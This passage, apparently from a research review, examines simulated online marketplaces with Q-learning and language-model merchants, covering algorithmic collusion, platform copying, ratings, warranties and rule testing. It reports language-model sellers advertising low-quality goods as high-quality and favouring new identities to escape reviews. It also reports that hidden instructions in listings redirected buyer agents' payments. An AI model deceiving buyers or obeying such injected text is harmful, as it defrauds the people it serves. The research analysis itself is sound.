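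The benchmark is the one-round equilibrium between two fully informed sellers. In the extreme case where every customer looks only at the sponsored product and the platform charges no commission, the model's equations give the following results for sellers that compete and for sellers that collude on both prices and bids.

| | Competing | Colluding |
|---|---|---|
| Bid per click | 0.23 | Almost 0 |
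| Advertising cost per sale | 0.68 | Almost 0 |
| Price | 2.10 | 1.80 |
| Customers who buy | 41% | 69% |
| Profit per seller | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| Consumer surplus | 0.13 | 0.29 |

In this model, advertising decides which seller a customer sees but doesn't bring in new customers. When both sellers bid more, each still wins half the time, and both pass part of the cost on to customers. If both bid almost nothing, they split the customers the same way at a much lower cost. They then make more money at a lower price because more people buy.

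When every customer compares both products, collusion instead raises prices. The sponsored place is then worthless, so colluding sellers have no advertising costs to save and can gain only by charging more. The competitive price is 1.47, and the learning sellers charged about 1.70. Between these extremes, the competitive price rises with the share of customers who look only at the top, while the fully collusive price falls. With the values used here, the two prices are equal when that share is about 69 percent.

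The Q-learning sellers followed the same pattern. They charged more than the competitive price when few customers looked only at the sponsored product, and less when many did. In the second case they earned only 30 to 40 percent of the extra profit available from full collusion, compared with about 80 percent when all customers compared both products. Prices also fell below the competitive level when each seller used separate algorithms for its price and its bid.

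The result depends on sellers paying for each click, which makes advertising part of the cost of each sale. If they instead paid a fixed sum for the sponsored place, the most profitable price in the extreme case would be 1.80 whatever they bid. Coordinating on lower bids would then increase sellers' profits without lowering prices.

*Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* proves that the competitive and fully collusive prices cross, and argues from this that the result should hold for other learning algorithms. The argument assumes that learners end up somewhere between competition and full collusion on both prices and bids, which the proof doesn't establish. Sellers might learn to keep prices high while still bidding against each other, and customers would then get no benefit from cheaper advertising.

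These sellers also may not have learned thoroughly. Each one observes both sellers' previous prices and its own previous bid, and chooses among 150 combinations of price and bid, so its table has 337,500 entries. Because exploration fades quickly, a seller makes only about 100,000 random choices, fewer than one per entry. In Calvano and colleagues' experiment, there were about 20 per entry. The low bids may therefore depend partly on the table's starting values. Rerunning the simulation with exploration that fades more slowly would test this.

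A platform that loses advertising revenue might set a reserve price, the lowest bid it will accept. In the simulation, when the reserve rose above what sellers had learned to bid, they learned to stay below it, and advertising revenue fell further. But this outcome depends on a modelling choice. If both bids are below the reserve, the platform gives one of the sellers the top place for free. A platform that left the place empty, or used it for its own product, would give sellers a reason to meet the reserve.

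### What the Amazon data show

To look for this pattern in a real market, the study collected the first page of Amazon results for 2,382 popular search terms every three hours between April 2024 and April 2025. It used the relationship between products' positions and their sales to estimate how far down the page customers look. Amazon does not reveal which sellers use pricing algorithms, so the study counted a seller as using one if its price had a correlation of at least 0.3 with the average price in its market. By this measure, 31 percent of sellers used one.

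| Average price | Few sellers counted as using algorithms | Many sellers counted as using algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Customers search far down the page | $30 | $33 |
| Customers stop early | $94 | $74 |

Where customers stopped early, prices were about $20 lower in markets with many apparent algorithm users, or about $25 lower after adjusting for differences between product categories. Where customers searched further, the $3 difference was too small to distinguish from chance, so the data offer little support for the prediction that algorithms raise prices there.

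These figures fit the theory but do not show that algorithms lowered any prices. The analysis compares different markets, and a category such as office products includes both pens and desks. Sellers' prices can also move together because their suppliers raise prices at the same time. The analysis compares prices, not bids, so it does not test whether algorithm users spend less on advertising. A stronger test would follow the same products before and after their sellers adopted software that sets both prices and bids.

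### Copying successful products

A platform can also earn money by selling its own version of a product a seller has shown to be popular. The fee-cap test by Seo and colleagues, described earlier, used a market with mostly safe products. Their second market has one safe product and three risky ones, and makes the effect of copying on exploration easier to see.

The safe product costs 50 to develop and earns either 100 or 50 per period, with equal probability. A risky product costs 120 and has a 20 percent chance of earning 200 per period, but otherwise earns nothing. The seller can offer only one product at a time. Once the platform copies a successful product, it takes all later earnings.

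The seller's optimal strategy is to always choose the product with the highest Gittins index. A product's index is the highest average earnings per period, after development costs, that the seller can get from it by dropping it at the right time. Later periods count for less in this average.

The delay matters most for risky products. Suppose the platform copies a successful product after three periods and the seller values each period's earnings at 90 percent of the previous period's. The expected earnings from a risky product are 0.2 × 200 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81) = 108, which is less than the cost of 120, so the seller won't develop it. If the platform waits four periods instead, expected earnings rise to 138 and the product becomes worth developing.

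The next table shows the platform's most profitable delays when it charges no fee. In the last column, the platform must also wait at least five periods before copying anything.

| | No copying | Same delay for all products | Separate delays | Separate delays, minimum of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay for the safe product | None | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Delay for risky products | None | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Value to the platform | 0 | 1,814 | 2,205 | 2,004 |
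| Value to the seller | 876 | 551 | 354 | 492 |
| Value to buyers | 2,510 | 3,098 | 3,259 | 3,217 |
| Products tried, on average | 2.9 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The rule raises the seller's value by 39 percent compared with separate delays and no minimum, but lowers the platform's by 9 percent and buyers' by 1 percent. It also leads the platform to wait longer before copying risky products, although the old delay of seven periods already complied. Without the rule, the safe product's index is about 45 and a risky product's is about 48, so the seller starts with a risky one. Five periods of protection raise the safe product's index to 71, so the seller tries the safe product first. Even if it does badly, it earns 50 per period, and the seller will move on only to a product with an index above 50. A risky product needs eight periods of protection to reach that level.

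Copying increases the number of products tried largely because the seller can offer only one at a time. A seller that finds a successful product keeps selling it and stops exploring, unless the platform copies it. Copying eventually forces the seller to develop another product, while the platform continues to sell the first. A seller that could offer several products at once would need less pressure to explore, so copying might do little except reduce the reward for success.

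The model also measures buyers' value by the total earnings of the products on offer. In the model, copying therefore can't help buyers by lowering prices, though lower prices are one of the main arguments for copying, and it can't hurt them by driving out a competitor. The figures for buyers mostly reflect how many successful products are on sale, and for how long.

### Two sellers that learn from each other's products

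With more than one seller, one seller's success shows the others what is worth selling, and sellers who offer the same product may reduce each other's earnings. The Gittins index no longer gives the best strategy, so Seo and colleagues train two sellers with deep Q-learning. They then hold one seller's strategy fixed and retrain the other to see whether it can do better. Training ends when neither seller can gain more than a small amount from retraining. This check could miss a better strategy because it uses the same learning method to look for one.

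The tests cover clustered markets, where both sellers prefer the same product, and diverse markets, where different development costs lead them to prefer different products.

| Market | Design | Platform's most profitable delay |
|---|---|---|
| Clustered, standard | One product is the most attractive to both sellers | About 2 periods |
| Clustered, high stakes | That product costs more to develop but earns 500 more per period if it succeeds | About 5 |
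| Diverse, two specialists | Each seller can afford to develop only its own speciality | About 2 |
| Diverse, specialist and generalist | The generalist can also afford the specialist's product | About 11 |

In the high-stakes market, the platform waits to copy products because no seller would pay to develop one that would be copied too soon. One seller then develops the popular product while the other tries something else. Copying quickly also leads the generalist to rush into the specialist's market to earn what it can before the copy arrives, which leaves buyers with less variety. The platform earns more by waiting until both sellers have a reason to develop their own products.

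A limit on copying is easiest to justify in the standard clustered market. The platform prefers a delay of about two periods in that market, while a delay of eight would be best for the market as a whole. But an eight-period minimum would change nothing in the market with a generalist, where the platform already waits longer. With two specialists, early copying does little to change what sellers develop, so the minimum would mainly move income from the platform to the sellers. A regulator would therefore need to know what kind of market it was regulating before setting a limit. It would also need to enforce the delay, because the model assumes that the platform keeps its promise even when a product turns out to be unusually profitable.

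### Different settings, different behaviour

In all three cases, sellers with the same goal and the same way of learning can serve customers well or badly, depending on how the platform makes its money. The platform's interests conflict most with customers' in recommendations, where the setting that earns the most commission is also the worst of the three settings for customers. With advertising, the platform loses revenue when sellers learn to bid less, but a commission on the extra sales can offset some of the loss. With copying, the platform needs sellers to keep developing products, so its interests partly match theirs.

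The cases also differ in how much they depend on learning. Advertising results could change if the sellers explored more. The single-seller results on copying involve no trial and error, so they depend entirely on the assumptions about the market. For recommendations, even the sellers' goal can matter less than the platform's. When Xu and colleagues programmed the hotels to maximise bookings instead of revenue, the hotels charged close to the $50 minimum under random or utility-maximising display. They charged $181 under the revenue-maximising recommender, because it would have dropped a cheaper hotel from the list.

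## Testing reputation and enforcement rules with language-model merchants

The merchants in the earlier experiments choose prices, bids or products from lists that the modeller wrote. They cannot describe a poor product as a good one, open a new account to escape bad reviews or send each other messages. Rules on ratings, warranties and fake accounts deal with this behaviour. Some researchers test such rules with merchants run by language models, which can write their own listings and messages.

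### How a language-model merchant decides

Instead of looking up prices in a table, as a Q-learning merchant does, a language-model merchant reads a description of its situation and writes its decision. Deshpande and Jacobson (2026), in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, use this procedure for firms that decide how much to produce:

1. The simulator sends the model a text with the firm's goal, its costs and a record of its past output, prices and profits.

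2. The text also includes two notes, one of plans and one of insights, that the model wrote in the previous period.

3. The model writes down its thoughts, new versions of both notes and its decision.

4. The simulator calculates the market price and each firm's profit, and adds them to the record.

The model's weights stay the same, so the firm adapts only because the text it reads changes. If the new notes omit a lesson, the model has to work it out again from the record. Some modellers also train the model on its results, which changes its weights.

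A language-model merchant needs far less practice than a Q-learner because it has already been trained on a lot of text about business. Deshpande and Jacobson's runs last up to 300 periods, while Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners needed hundreds of thousands. A language model can also respond to a penalty as soon as the penalty is described to it, whereas a Q-learner has to incur it several times first. However, the response may depend on how the modeller words the rule, and every decision requires running a large model. It is also harder to check whether the merchant could have done better.

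### A market where sellers can lie

Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, built a simulator called TruthMarketTwin to compare ratings with enforceable warranties. It has ten sellers and ten buyers, and all of them use GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Each run has ten rounds:

1. In some versions, sellers first exchange messages.

2. Each seller gets $18 for production. It decides how many units to make, their true quality and the quality to advertise. Unspent money does not carry over.

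3. Buyers take turns in random order. They see the advertised quality, the price and the seller's ratings.

4. Buyers discover the true quality and give each purchase a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which becomes public after a delay.

From a certain round on, a seller can also use its turn to take a new identity and clear its ratings. The platform sets the prices, so lying about quality is the main way to earn more.

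| Dollars per unit | Cost | Price | Value to buyer | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High quality, sold honestly | 4 | 8 | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| Low quality, sold honestly | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Low quality, sold as high | 2 | 8 | 4 | 6 | −4 |

In the second version of the market, sellers may attach a warranty to a listing. For a product advertised as high quality, the seller puts up a deposit of $8. A cheated buyer who pays $1 to challenge the seller receives the deposit, so the seller loses $2 on the sale instead of earning $6. If buyers challenge a share p of the lies, a seller who lies under warranty earns an average of 6 − 8p dollars per sale, which is less than the honest profit of $4 once p exceeds a quarter.

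The table shows averages over five runs of each version.

| | Ratings only | Ratings and warranties |
|---|---|---|
| Units sold | 357 | 462 |
| High quality, sold honestly | 216 | 365 |
| Low quality, sold honestly | 95 | 83 |
| Low quality, sold as high | 46 | 14 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

Deception fell from 13 percent of sales to 3 percent. The 32 fewer deceptive sales account for only about $127 of the buyers' $709 gain, and nearly all the rest came from sellers making more high-quality goods. Sellers left about 36 percent of their production money unspent with ratings alone, compared with 8 percent when warranties were available. Some of the unspent money may belong to sellers that used their turn to take a new identity, which happened about 11 times per run.

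The experiment is also a poor test of ratings, because buyers had so much money that every listing sold, however bad the seller's record. A seller could earn $54 a round from nine low-quality units advertised as high quality, or $16 from four high-quality units advertised honestly. Lei and colleagues point out that a seller maximising profit would lie every time. The GPT-4o sellers lied much less often, perhaps because they were told that better ratings might attract more buyers, although ratings had no such effect in this market.

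The warranties also gave sellers no financial reason to be honest. Unwarranted goods sold just as well, so a seller could leave off the warranty, lie and keep the $6. The remaining liars seem to have done this, since their 14 deceptive sales brought in an average of exactly $84, or $6 each, and none of them appears to have lost a deposit. The other sellers became more honest although no penalty forced them to. The game has few enough choices for Q-learning sellers to play it, and they might well discover that unwarranted lies earn the most. Running the market with both kinds of seller would show whether the warranty works through its incentives or only through how GPT-4o responds to the rule's wording.

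Warranties would be more effective if buyers were more careful. Lei and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists in which buyers reject high-quality claims without a warranty and challenge every lie, so sellers of good products always offer a warranty. The platform must still be able to establish what the buyer received. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) is about how to design reputation penalties for language-model sellers when the truth is unknown.

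### What the sellers said and what they did

Lei and colleagues also interviewed the sellers during the runs, without storing the questions in the sellers' memory. All the sellers said they would sell low-quality goods in a final round after which their reputation would disappear, and 63 percent of answers favoured taking a new identity to escape bad reviews. The wording of the questions makes these figures hard to interpret. When asking about new identities, the researchers told every seller that it had many bad reviews because of past fraud, whatever its actual record. They also asked whether sellers would cut their prices to build a reputation, although the market did not allow price cuts.

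Lei and colleagues also started some runs by telling sellers about higher platform fees, a price war or an urgent debt. Surprisingly, with ratings alone, these runs had only 7 to 10 deceptive sales each, compared with 46 in the main experiment. This drop was larger than the one seen with warranties. The cause is unclear because sellers in these runs could also talk to each other, and the paper is inconsistent about whether they could do so in the main experiment. A run with ordinary conversation and no bad news would help separate the effect of conversation from that of financial pressure.

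Adding warranties reduced deception further, to zero under fee pressure and to one sale per run under debt. Under the price-war message, it reduced deceptive sales only from 10 to 8. Such messages may not represent real pressure well. The debt message demanded a loan payment of $8,400 from sellers who earned about $150 in a whole run, and the price-war message went to sellers who could not change their prices.

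### One seller with many names

Buyers in *Agent Bazaar* can decline to buy, so ratings can affect sales. Twelve sellers offer used cars to twelve buyers over 50 rounds. One deceiver controls three, six or nine of the sellers and advertises poor cars as better ones, using several writing styles. When fewer than 30 percent of recent votes for one of these sellers are positive, the deceiver replaces it with a new one that starts at 80 percent. A poor car is worth $5,000 to a buyer, so a buyer who pays $30,000 for one loses $25,000.

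With three fake sellers, the deceiver received less than 5 percent of revenue. With nine, its share was 10 to 17 percent, depending on which model the buyers used. Buyers also made fewer purchases, about six a round instead of ten. Some of that caution was justified, because only three honest sellers remained.

Honest sellers kept almost perfect ratings, while fake sellers' ratings fell to between 40 and 50 percent. The ratings were therefore informative, but it is unclear how much they helped buyers. Karten, Crow and Jin, who built the market, also ran it with ratings hidden but report results only for runs with visible ratings. Buyers may have recognised many of the fakes from their prices and descriptions. When Karten and colleagues instructed buyers to compare each car's price, description and rating, the deceiver's share of revenue fell by about 30 percent in the market with six fake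 sellers.

They then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen 3.5, a fairly small model with 9 billion parameters, as one of the twelve buyers. Its detection rate for fake sellers rose from 88 to 92 percent, and its purchase rate from them was 11 percent. But its purchase rate from honest sellers was also low, between 17 and 33 percent during training.

Detection made up 40 percent of the training reward, but a buyer can achieve perfect detection by refusing every car. If the purchase rates are shares of the listings of each kind, the buyer accepts 25 percent of honest listings and 11 percent of fake ones. With five honest sellers and seven fake ones, 38 percent of its purchases would still come from fakes. The improvement in detection is also small compared with its variation during training, from 87 to 95 percent. A platform that tested a fraud filter this way would need to count the honest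 sales lost as well as the fraud avoided.

### Ratings in a market of 4,000 Q-learners

*Designing Reputation Systems for Manufacturing Data Trading Markets* (Yamamoto and Hayashi, 2025) studies ratings on a much larger scale. Its market has 2,000 providers of industrial data and 2,000 buyers, all of whom use Q-learning. Every month for ten years, each provider chooses one of four combinations of price and quality, and each buyer chooses whether to emphasise price, quality or trust. One run therefore involves 480,000 choices, which would be very expensive with language models.

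The buyers' rewards come partly from real behaviour. Yamamoto and Hayashi applied inverse reinforcement learning, which estimates what people value from what they do, to records of 500 users of Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. Because Kaggle users do not buy data, votes served as a proxy for both purchases and interest in reputation. The estimated weights were 0.68 for reputation and 0.31 for quality. But Yamamoto and Hayashi had selected users who voted often, which may largely explain the high weight on reputation.

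Yamamoto and Hayashi compared five ways of calculating ratings with a market that had none. Without ratings, the combined revenue of providers and the platform was lowest, but average data quality was highest. A system based on PageRank, Google's original formula for ranking web pages, produced the most revenue and the lowest quality, because a few highly ranked providers attracted much of the trade. PeerTrust, which gives more weight to recent reviews and credible reviewers, spread sales more evenly. They then combined PeerTrust with a system that rates providers with few reviews cautiously, and found that prices followed quality more closely than under any other system.

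The fall in quality is weak evidence that ratings do harm, because buyers in this market can see quality directly, while the study starts from the premise that real data buyers cannot. Adding ratings makes buyers pay less attention to quality itself. Providers also cannot lie, so ratings have no fraud to prevent. TruthMarketTwin hides quality but lets every seller sell everything. Of the three markets, only *Agent Bazaar* gives ratings a fair chance to discipline sellers, because it hides quality and lets buyers decline to buy.

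Yamamoto and Hayashi call revenue "welfare", but revenue leaves out what buyers gain, so a system that concentrates trade among a few expensive providers can score well. They also acknowledge that they did not test how the findings depend on their parameters.

### Sellers that undercut each other into bankruptcy

Q-learning sellers often charge more than the competitive price, but language models can charge less, as a second market in *Agent Bazaar* shows. Five firms sell the same product, which costs them 1 per unit. Each day, about 30 customers compare three firms each and buy from the cheapest. A firm that runs out of cash closes permanently.

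| Model running the firms | Firms bankrupt within a year | Final price relative to unit cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 3.42 |
| GPT 5.4 | 67% | 3.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 1.94 |

With the first two models, firms undercut each other until they sold below cost. Most closed, and the survivors raised their prices. The figures come from three runs per model, so 87 percent means 13 of 15 firms.

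The market's design makes survival difficult. Each firm pays 2 a day in overheads and a daily tax of 5 percent of its cash. A firm that started with 500 and sold exactly at cost would go bankrupt after 51 days, and a successful firm cannot keep large savings for a price war. A lower tax might prevent some of the bankruptcies even if the sellers behaved the same way.

Karten and colleagues instructed some firms to keep their prices above cost and not to match competitors' price cuts. This often helped when customers saw only one firm. When customers compared all five, at least 65 percent of firms went bankrupt with every model, even if all five had the instruction. A rule that showed customers more sellers would therefore look dangerous in this market. A competition authority may also dislike the instruction, because a cartel would give its members similar advice.

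Training worked better than the instruction. When the trained version of Qwen 3.5 ran the price-holding firms, 68 percent of the other firms survived, compared with none before training. The average price settled at about twice the unit cost.

### Making only the largest firms compete

Deshpande and Jacobson test a rule against high prices that applies to only one or two firms. In their Cournot market, firms choose how much to produce, and total output determines the price. They can also invest up to 20 percent of their initial profit to reduce costs. Five firms start with market shares of 35, 25, 20, 15 and 5 percent.

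When GPT-4 ran all five firms, average prices were 12 to 32 percent above the Nash equilibrium. The four largest firms produced less than their equilibrium quantities, while the smallest produced more and took advantage of the high price.

The rule requires the largest firm, or the two largest, to play a best response. Each period, a firm under the rule must choose the output and investment that would earn it the most if its rivals repeated their last output. It may not hold back production in the hope that its rivals will do the same. Prices moved closer to equilibrium with one firm under the rule and almost reached it with two. Results were similar in a six-firm market.

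Part of this effect is simple arithmetic. At equilibrium, the five firms make 1,000 units and the price is 1. Suppose every firm without a prescribed strategy makes a fifth less, and investment stays the same. The model's equations then give these prices:

| Firms that must play a best response | Total output | Price |
|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 1.25 |
| The largest | 894 | 1.12 |
| The two largest | 954 | 1.05 |

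The regulated firms fill much of the gap even if no other firm changes. In the simulations, the unregulated firms also moved closer to their equilibrium quantities, so the rule influenced the language models too.

The case for calling the high prices collusion is weaker. Deshpande and Jacobson argue that GPT-4 could find the best strategy, because it did so in all three runs against a rival that always played the equilibrium. But the instructions stated how much the firm had produced and invested "last time", and these were the equilibrium values, so GPT-4 could have succeeded by repeating them. They also show that firms playing best responses would have returned to equilibrium within a few periods, but the program that calculated those responses had the market's equations, which the language models lacked.

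The demand formula also makes cutting output unusually attractive. The price is 1,000 divided by total output, so customers always spend 1,000 in total. If all the firms produce less, their costs fall but their combined revenue doesn't. In a market where customers could leave, the models might cut output less, and there would be less for the rule to correct. A real regulator would also need to know demand and a firm's costs to check whether the firm was complying. Deshpande and Jacobson expect strict enforcement to be difficult in changing markets.

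### Buyers' agents and the first offer

A rule for sellers may fail if the software that chooses for customers has systematic tendencies. *Magentic Marketplace*, a Microsoft study by Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), simulates markets with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, all represented by language models. A customer's agent searches for businesses, asks about their products, receives offers and pays.

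Bansal and colleagues tested the effect of search order by listing three identical businesses in different positions. The stronger models chose each position about equally often. A small model, Qwen3-4B, chose the third business in 57 to 67 percent of cases.

The order of offers mattered far more. Agents accepted the first offer 60 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the model and market. Even the least biased model chose the first offer 60 percent of the time and the third 13 percent. If the businesses in this test were identical too, customers lost nothing by accepting the first offer. The result would then show that agents do not wait, but not that they would turn down a better offer that arrived later.

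When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total benefit fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o and by 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents still contacted only a few businesses. False claims in business descriptions, such as invented awards, also misled some models, and hidden instructions could redirect all of their payments to the dishonest business.

Bansal and colleagues warn that businesses might compete to answer fastest instead of improving their offers. Their simulation cannot show this, because neither its businesses nor its customers learn from past results. A platform could test a rule that holds all offers for a minute and then shows them together. The test would need businesses that adapt, because businesses that no longer gained from speed might cut prices or write more persuasive offers.

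### Can the models run a shop?

If a merchant goes bankrupt after a new fee, the modeller needs to know whether it could have run the business without the fee. Several benchmarks measure this by giving one model a shop in an otherwise fixed market. In *RetailBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had seven models run a supermarket for 180 days. Only a few survived, and even the best did far worse than a strategy with access to hidden information.

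Newer models can run simulated stores profitably. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team and others, models run several online stores for a simulated year. GPT-5.6 Sol turned 100,000 yuan into more than 1.4 million but ranked 16th of 18 models on avoiding fraud. Qwen3.8-Max-Preview negotiated lower supplier prices over repeated orders, which is evidence of learning without training. *MerchantBench* (2026) adds measures relevant to enforcement, such as fines, store ratings and problems with orders.

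Customers and suppliers in *E-Commerce Bench* follow fixed formulas, so the benchmark cannot show how competing merchants would react to a rule and to each other. Benchmarks like this are more useful for choosing competent merchants before testing a rule.

### Wording, model versions and textbook answers

A modeller can change a Q-learner's behaviour through its learning settings. A language model's behaviour also depends on its instructions, and their effect is harder to predict. TruthMarketTwin's instructions list the profit from advertising low-quality goods as high-quality, so its sellers do not have to think of doing this themselves. Repeating the test with several neutral descriptions of the same market would show how much the result depends on the wording.

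The model version can matter just as much. In the price-war market, changing the model lowered the bankruptcy rate from 87 percent to zero. Newer versions are not always better. Against the fixed rival, GPT-4 found the Cournot equilibrium in all three runs, GPT-4o in two and GPT-4 Turbo in one. A company may also withdraw a model, making it impossible to repeat the experiment exactly.

Language models' training data also includes a great deal of economics. A seller that sees a "reputation" system, a "warrant" and a table of payoffs may recognise a standard experiment and give the textbook answer. The warranty result is consistent with this, because warranties encourage honesty in theory, but sellers in this market could earn more by lying and not offering a warranty. A modeller can distinguish recall from reasoning by disguising the setting or changing the payoffs so that the textbook answer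 loses money.

A study with human buyers also found less cheating under warranties, which Lei and colleagues see as support for their simulator. However, the sellers in that study were language models too, so it provides little evidence about how human sellers would behave.

Cost limits the number of runs. Johnson and colleagues averaged results over 1,000 runs, while the language-model experiments described here mostly use three or five per condition. If a rule has no effect and a modeller does three runs with it and three without, there is still a 1 in 20 chance that all three runs with the rule will have better results than all three without it. With five runs of each, the chance falls to 1 in 252. Recording hundreds of periods within each run does not make up for having few runs, because prices that start high may stay high throughout a run.

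### When real merchants use the same models

The case for simulating merchants with language models is strongest where real merchants delegate decisions to such models. The simulated seller is then the same kind of decision-maker that the rule will affect, so it doesn't need to behave like a person. Bansal and colleagues note that Amazon and Expedia already use agents to deal with customers, and that Google has introduced standards for agents to communicate and make payments.

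A platform in such a market could ask merchants which models and instructions they use, and build its simulated sellers from a representative sample. The simulated sellers should also have the merchants' tools, since a model that calls a separate pricing program may behave very differently from one that sets the price itself. The models' knowledge of economics from training data would then belong in the test, because the real sellers have it too.

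Test results would still depend on the model version, as would outcomes in the real market. If many merchants switched from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Gemini 3 Flash, a stable market might turn into a price war even if the rules stayed the same. The platform would therefore need to repeat its tests when merchants change models, and also test markets where different models compete.

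## Checking whether the result comes from the learning method

A rule can do well in a simulation because of the way the simulated merchants learn. Suppose they charge high prices only because they stopped trying lower ones too early. A rule that makes them experiment again will bring prices down in the simulation, but it may not lower the prices of real merchants who already know what a lower price would earn.

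The best-studied example is the dispute over why Q-learning sellers reach high prices, as they did in Calvano and colleagues' 2020 experiment. Critics argue that the sellers explore too little and learn too slowly for any real market, and that prices change with the algorithm and its settings.

### Genuine and spurious collusion

Economists generally speak of collusion only when firms keep prices high by rewarding each other for cooperating and punishing price cuts. Calvano and colleagues call this genuine collusion in *Algorithmic collusion: Genuine or spurious?*, a 2023 follow-up to their experiment. Collusion is spurious if sellers charge high prices only because they have failed to notice that a price cut would raise their profits.

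Customers pay the same whether the collusion is real or spurious, but different rules will help them in each case. Banerjee's order book, for example, protects a merchant from retaliation when it cuts its price. Spurious collusion involves no retaliation, so the platform might do better to tell merchants what they would have earned at other prices.

### Learning only from the price charged

A standard Q-learning seller updates its estimate only for the price it has just charged. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023) call this asynchronous learning in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* and compare it with synchronous learning, in which the seller also works out what every other price would have earned against its rival's price. For this, it must know the demand formula and see the rival's price.

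In the simplest market, two sellers offer identical products at a unit cost of 2, and customers buy from the cheaper one if it charges no more than 10. The sellers have no memory and seek only the current round's profit, so neither can threaten the other. The highest one-round equilibrium price is 2.13. Synchronous sellers reached it in all 100 runs, after about 105 rounds. Asynchronous sellers settled at a median price of 8.34, and never below 5.06.

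An example with invented estimates shows how asynchronous sellers get stuck. Both sellers charge 8 and share one unit of demand, so each earns 3. Seller 1 would earn 5.90 if it cut its price to 7.90. But when it last tried 7.90, its rival was charging 5 and it sold nothing, so its estimate of what it would earn at that price has fallen to 2.50. It therefore keeps charging 8, and the estimate never changes. A synchronous seller with a learning rate of 0.1 would raise the estimate to 2.84 after one round and 3.15 after two, and would then cut its price.

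Asker and colleagues prove that asynchronous sellers can settle at any price on the grid, depending on their starting estimates. Synchronous sellers that ignore the future can settle only at a one-round equilibrium. A modeller can therefore use these synchronous sellers to check the benchmark price before testing a rule.

Knowing only that a higher price never increases sales leads asynchronous sellers to settle on lower prices. A seller that sold nothing at 6 can then conclude that it would have sold nothing at 7 and lower its estimate for 7 too. With this knowledge, sellers settled between 2.03 and 3.84 in every run. Adding competitors also lowered prices. The median was 2.84 with three asynchronous sellers and 2.13 with four.

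The results change when sellers remember the last round's prices and value the next round's profit at 95 percent of this round's. The highest one-round equilibrium price in this version is 2.51, because the price grid is coarser.

| Median price with patient sellers | Learn only from the price charged | Learn from every price |
|---|---|---|
| Two sellers | 10.00 | 6.25 |
| Two sellers that also experiment at random | 9.58 | 4.59 |
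| Three sellers | 9.17 | 3.34 |

Even the synchronous sellers now charge well above the equilibrium price, so asynchronous learning cannot be the only cause of high prices. These sellers correctly calculate what a price cut would earn today, but they may still be wrong about later rounds, because they never see how their rival would respond.

Asynchronous sellers that remembered past prices but ignored the future charged a median of 8.75, which is 83 percent of the way from the equilibrium price to 10. Punishment could not have influenced these sellers, so a modeller who attributed the whole gap to learned threats would have been mostly wrong in this market.

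### What better exploration changes

Calvano and colleagues (2023) reply that spurious collusion comes from a particular way of exploring. In the simplest market, a seller can earn at most 8 in a round. Asker and colleagues' sellers start with estimates between 10 and 20, and they explore only because these estimates are above that maximum. They stop exploring once a price earns more than their estimates for the other prices, even if some of those estimates are wrong. The sellers in the 2020 experiment instead tried prices at random.

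To compare the two methods, Calvano and colleagues (2023) ran 1,000 simulations for each setting in a similar market, with a unit cost of 1 and customers willing to pay up to 2. When sellers had no memory, high starting estimates led to high prices. Random exploration almost always led to a price of about 1.07, the lowest permitted price above cost. With 100 permitted prices instead of 15, the price was almost exactly the unit cost.

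They then gave the sellers a memory of one round. With high starting estimates, prices stayed high even when the sellers put almost no weight on future profits. With random exploration, impatient sellers charged competitive prices, and prices rose with patience until the sellers earned more than 80 percent of the monopoly profit. Forced price cuts triggered punishment among the patient sellers that had explored at random, but not in the cases where punishment could not work.

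An easy check for any simulated market is to remove the merchants' memory or their patience, as Calvano and colleagues also did in 2020. If prices stay high in either case, the threat of punishment is not keeping them high.

Asker and colleagues had also tried random experimentation in the market without memory, and found that it only partly solved the problem. In their most intensive version, the median price was still 4.15. The difference may lie in how the experimentation ended. Their sellers were still choosing random prices 40 percent of the time when experimentation stopped abruptly after 10,000 rounds, and they had tried the least-used price 48 times. In the 2023 follow-up, experimentation faded gradually and gave each price about 170 random trials. A report on a rule test should therefore state how often merchants tried each price and how their experimentation ended, not just that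 they experimented.

### If firms choose how much to explore

Even if more exploration would lower prices, firms may not want it. In *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, Conjeaud (2026) models two firms that each use a Q-learning seller without memory. Each firm chooses a constant exploration rate to maximize its long-run average profit. Conjeaud proves that in every equilibrium where each firm picks a single rate, both earn more than they would in the one-round equilibrium.

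The proof depends on what a firm can achieve by not exploring at all:

- If its rival does explore, the firm that does not eventually settles on the competitive price. It earns more than the competitive profit, because its rival sometimes experiments with higher prices. The rival pays for those experiments and earns less than the competitive profit.

- If neither firm explores, some starting estimates lock both into high prices, and none leave either firm with less than the competitive profit in the long run. On average, both therefore earn more than the competitive profit.

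A firm can thus always beat the competitive profit by choosing zero exploration, so it would never accept less in equilibrium.

The theorem does not establish how much more the firms earn, so Conjeaud simulated the logit market for 1,600 pairs of exploration rates, with 50 runs of 2 million rounds for each pair. Besides the equilibrium with no exploration, the simulations produced one in which both firms explored more than would have maximised their joint profit. Simulations of a simpler two-action game suggest that this happens because a seller that explores more discovers sooner that undercutting is profitable, and gains from it while its rival is still cooperating. Competition over exploration rates therefore weakens the collusion but does not eliminate it.

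Conjeaud calls these outcomes collusive, but the sellers have no memory and so cannot punish each other, which makes the collusion spurious in Calvano and colleagues' terms. These outcomes also arise at moderate rates of random exploration, which suggests that high starting estimates are not their only cause.

The firms in this model can choose only one setting of one algorithm, and losses in the early rounds do not count. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) similarly describes exploration in earlier studies as a kind of "costless pre-game". A real firm may switch off its software or buy a different product if it loses money for a year while the software is experimenting.

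### Different algorithms

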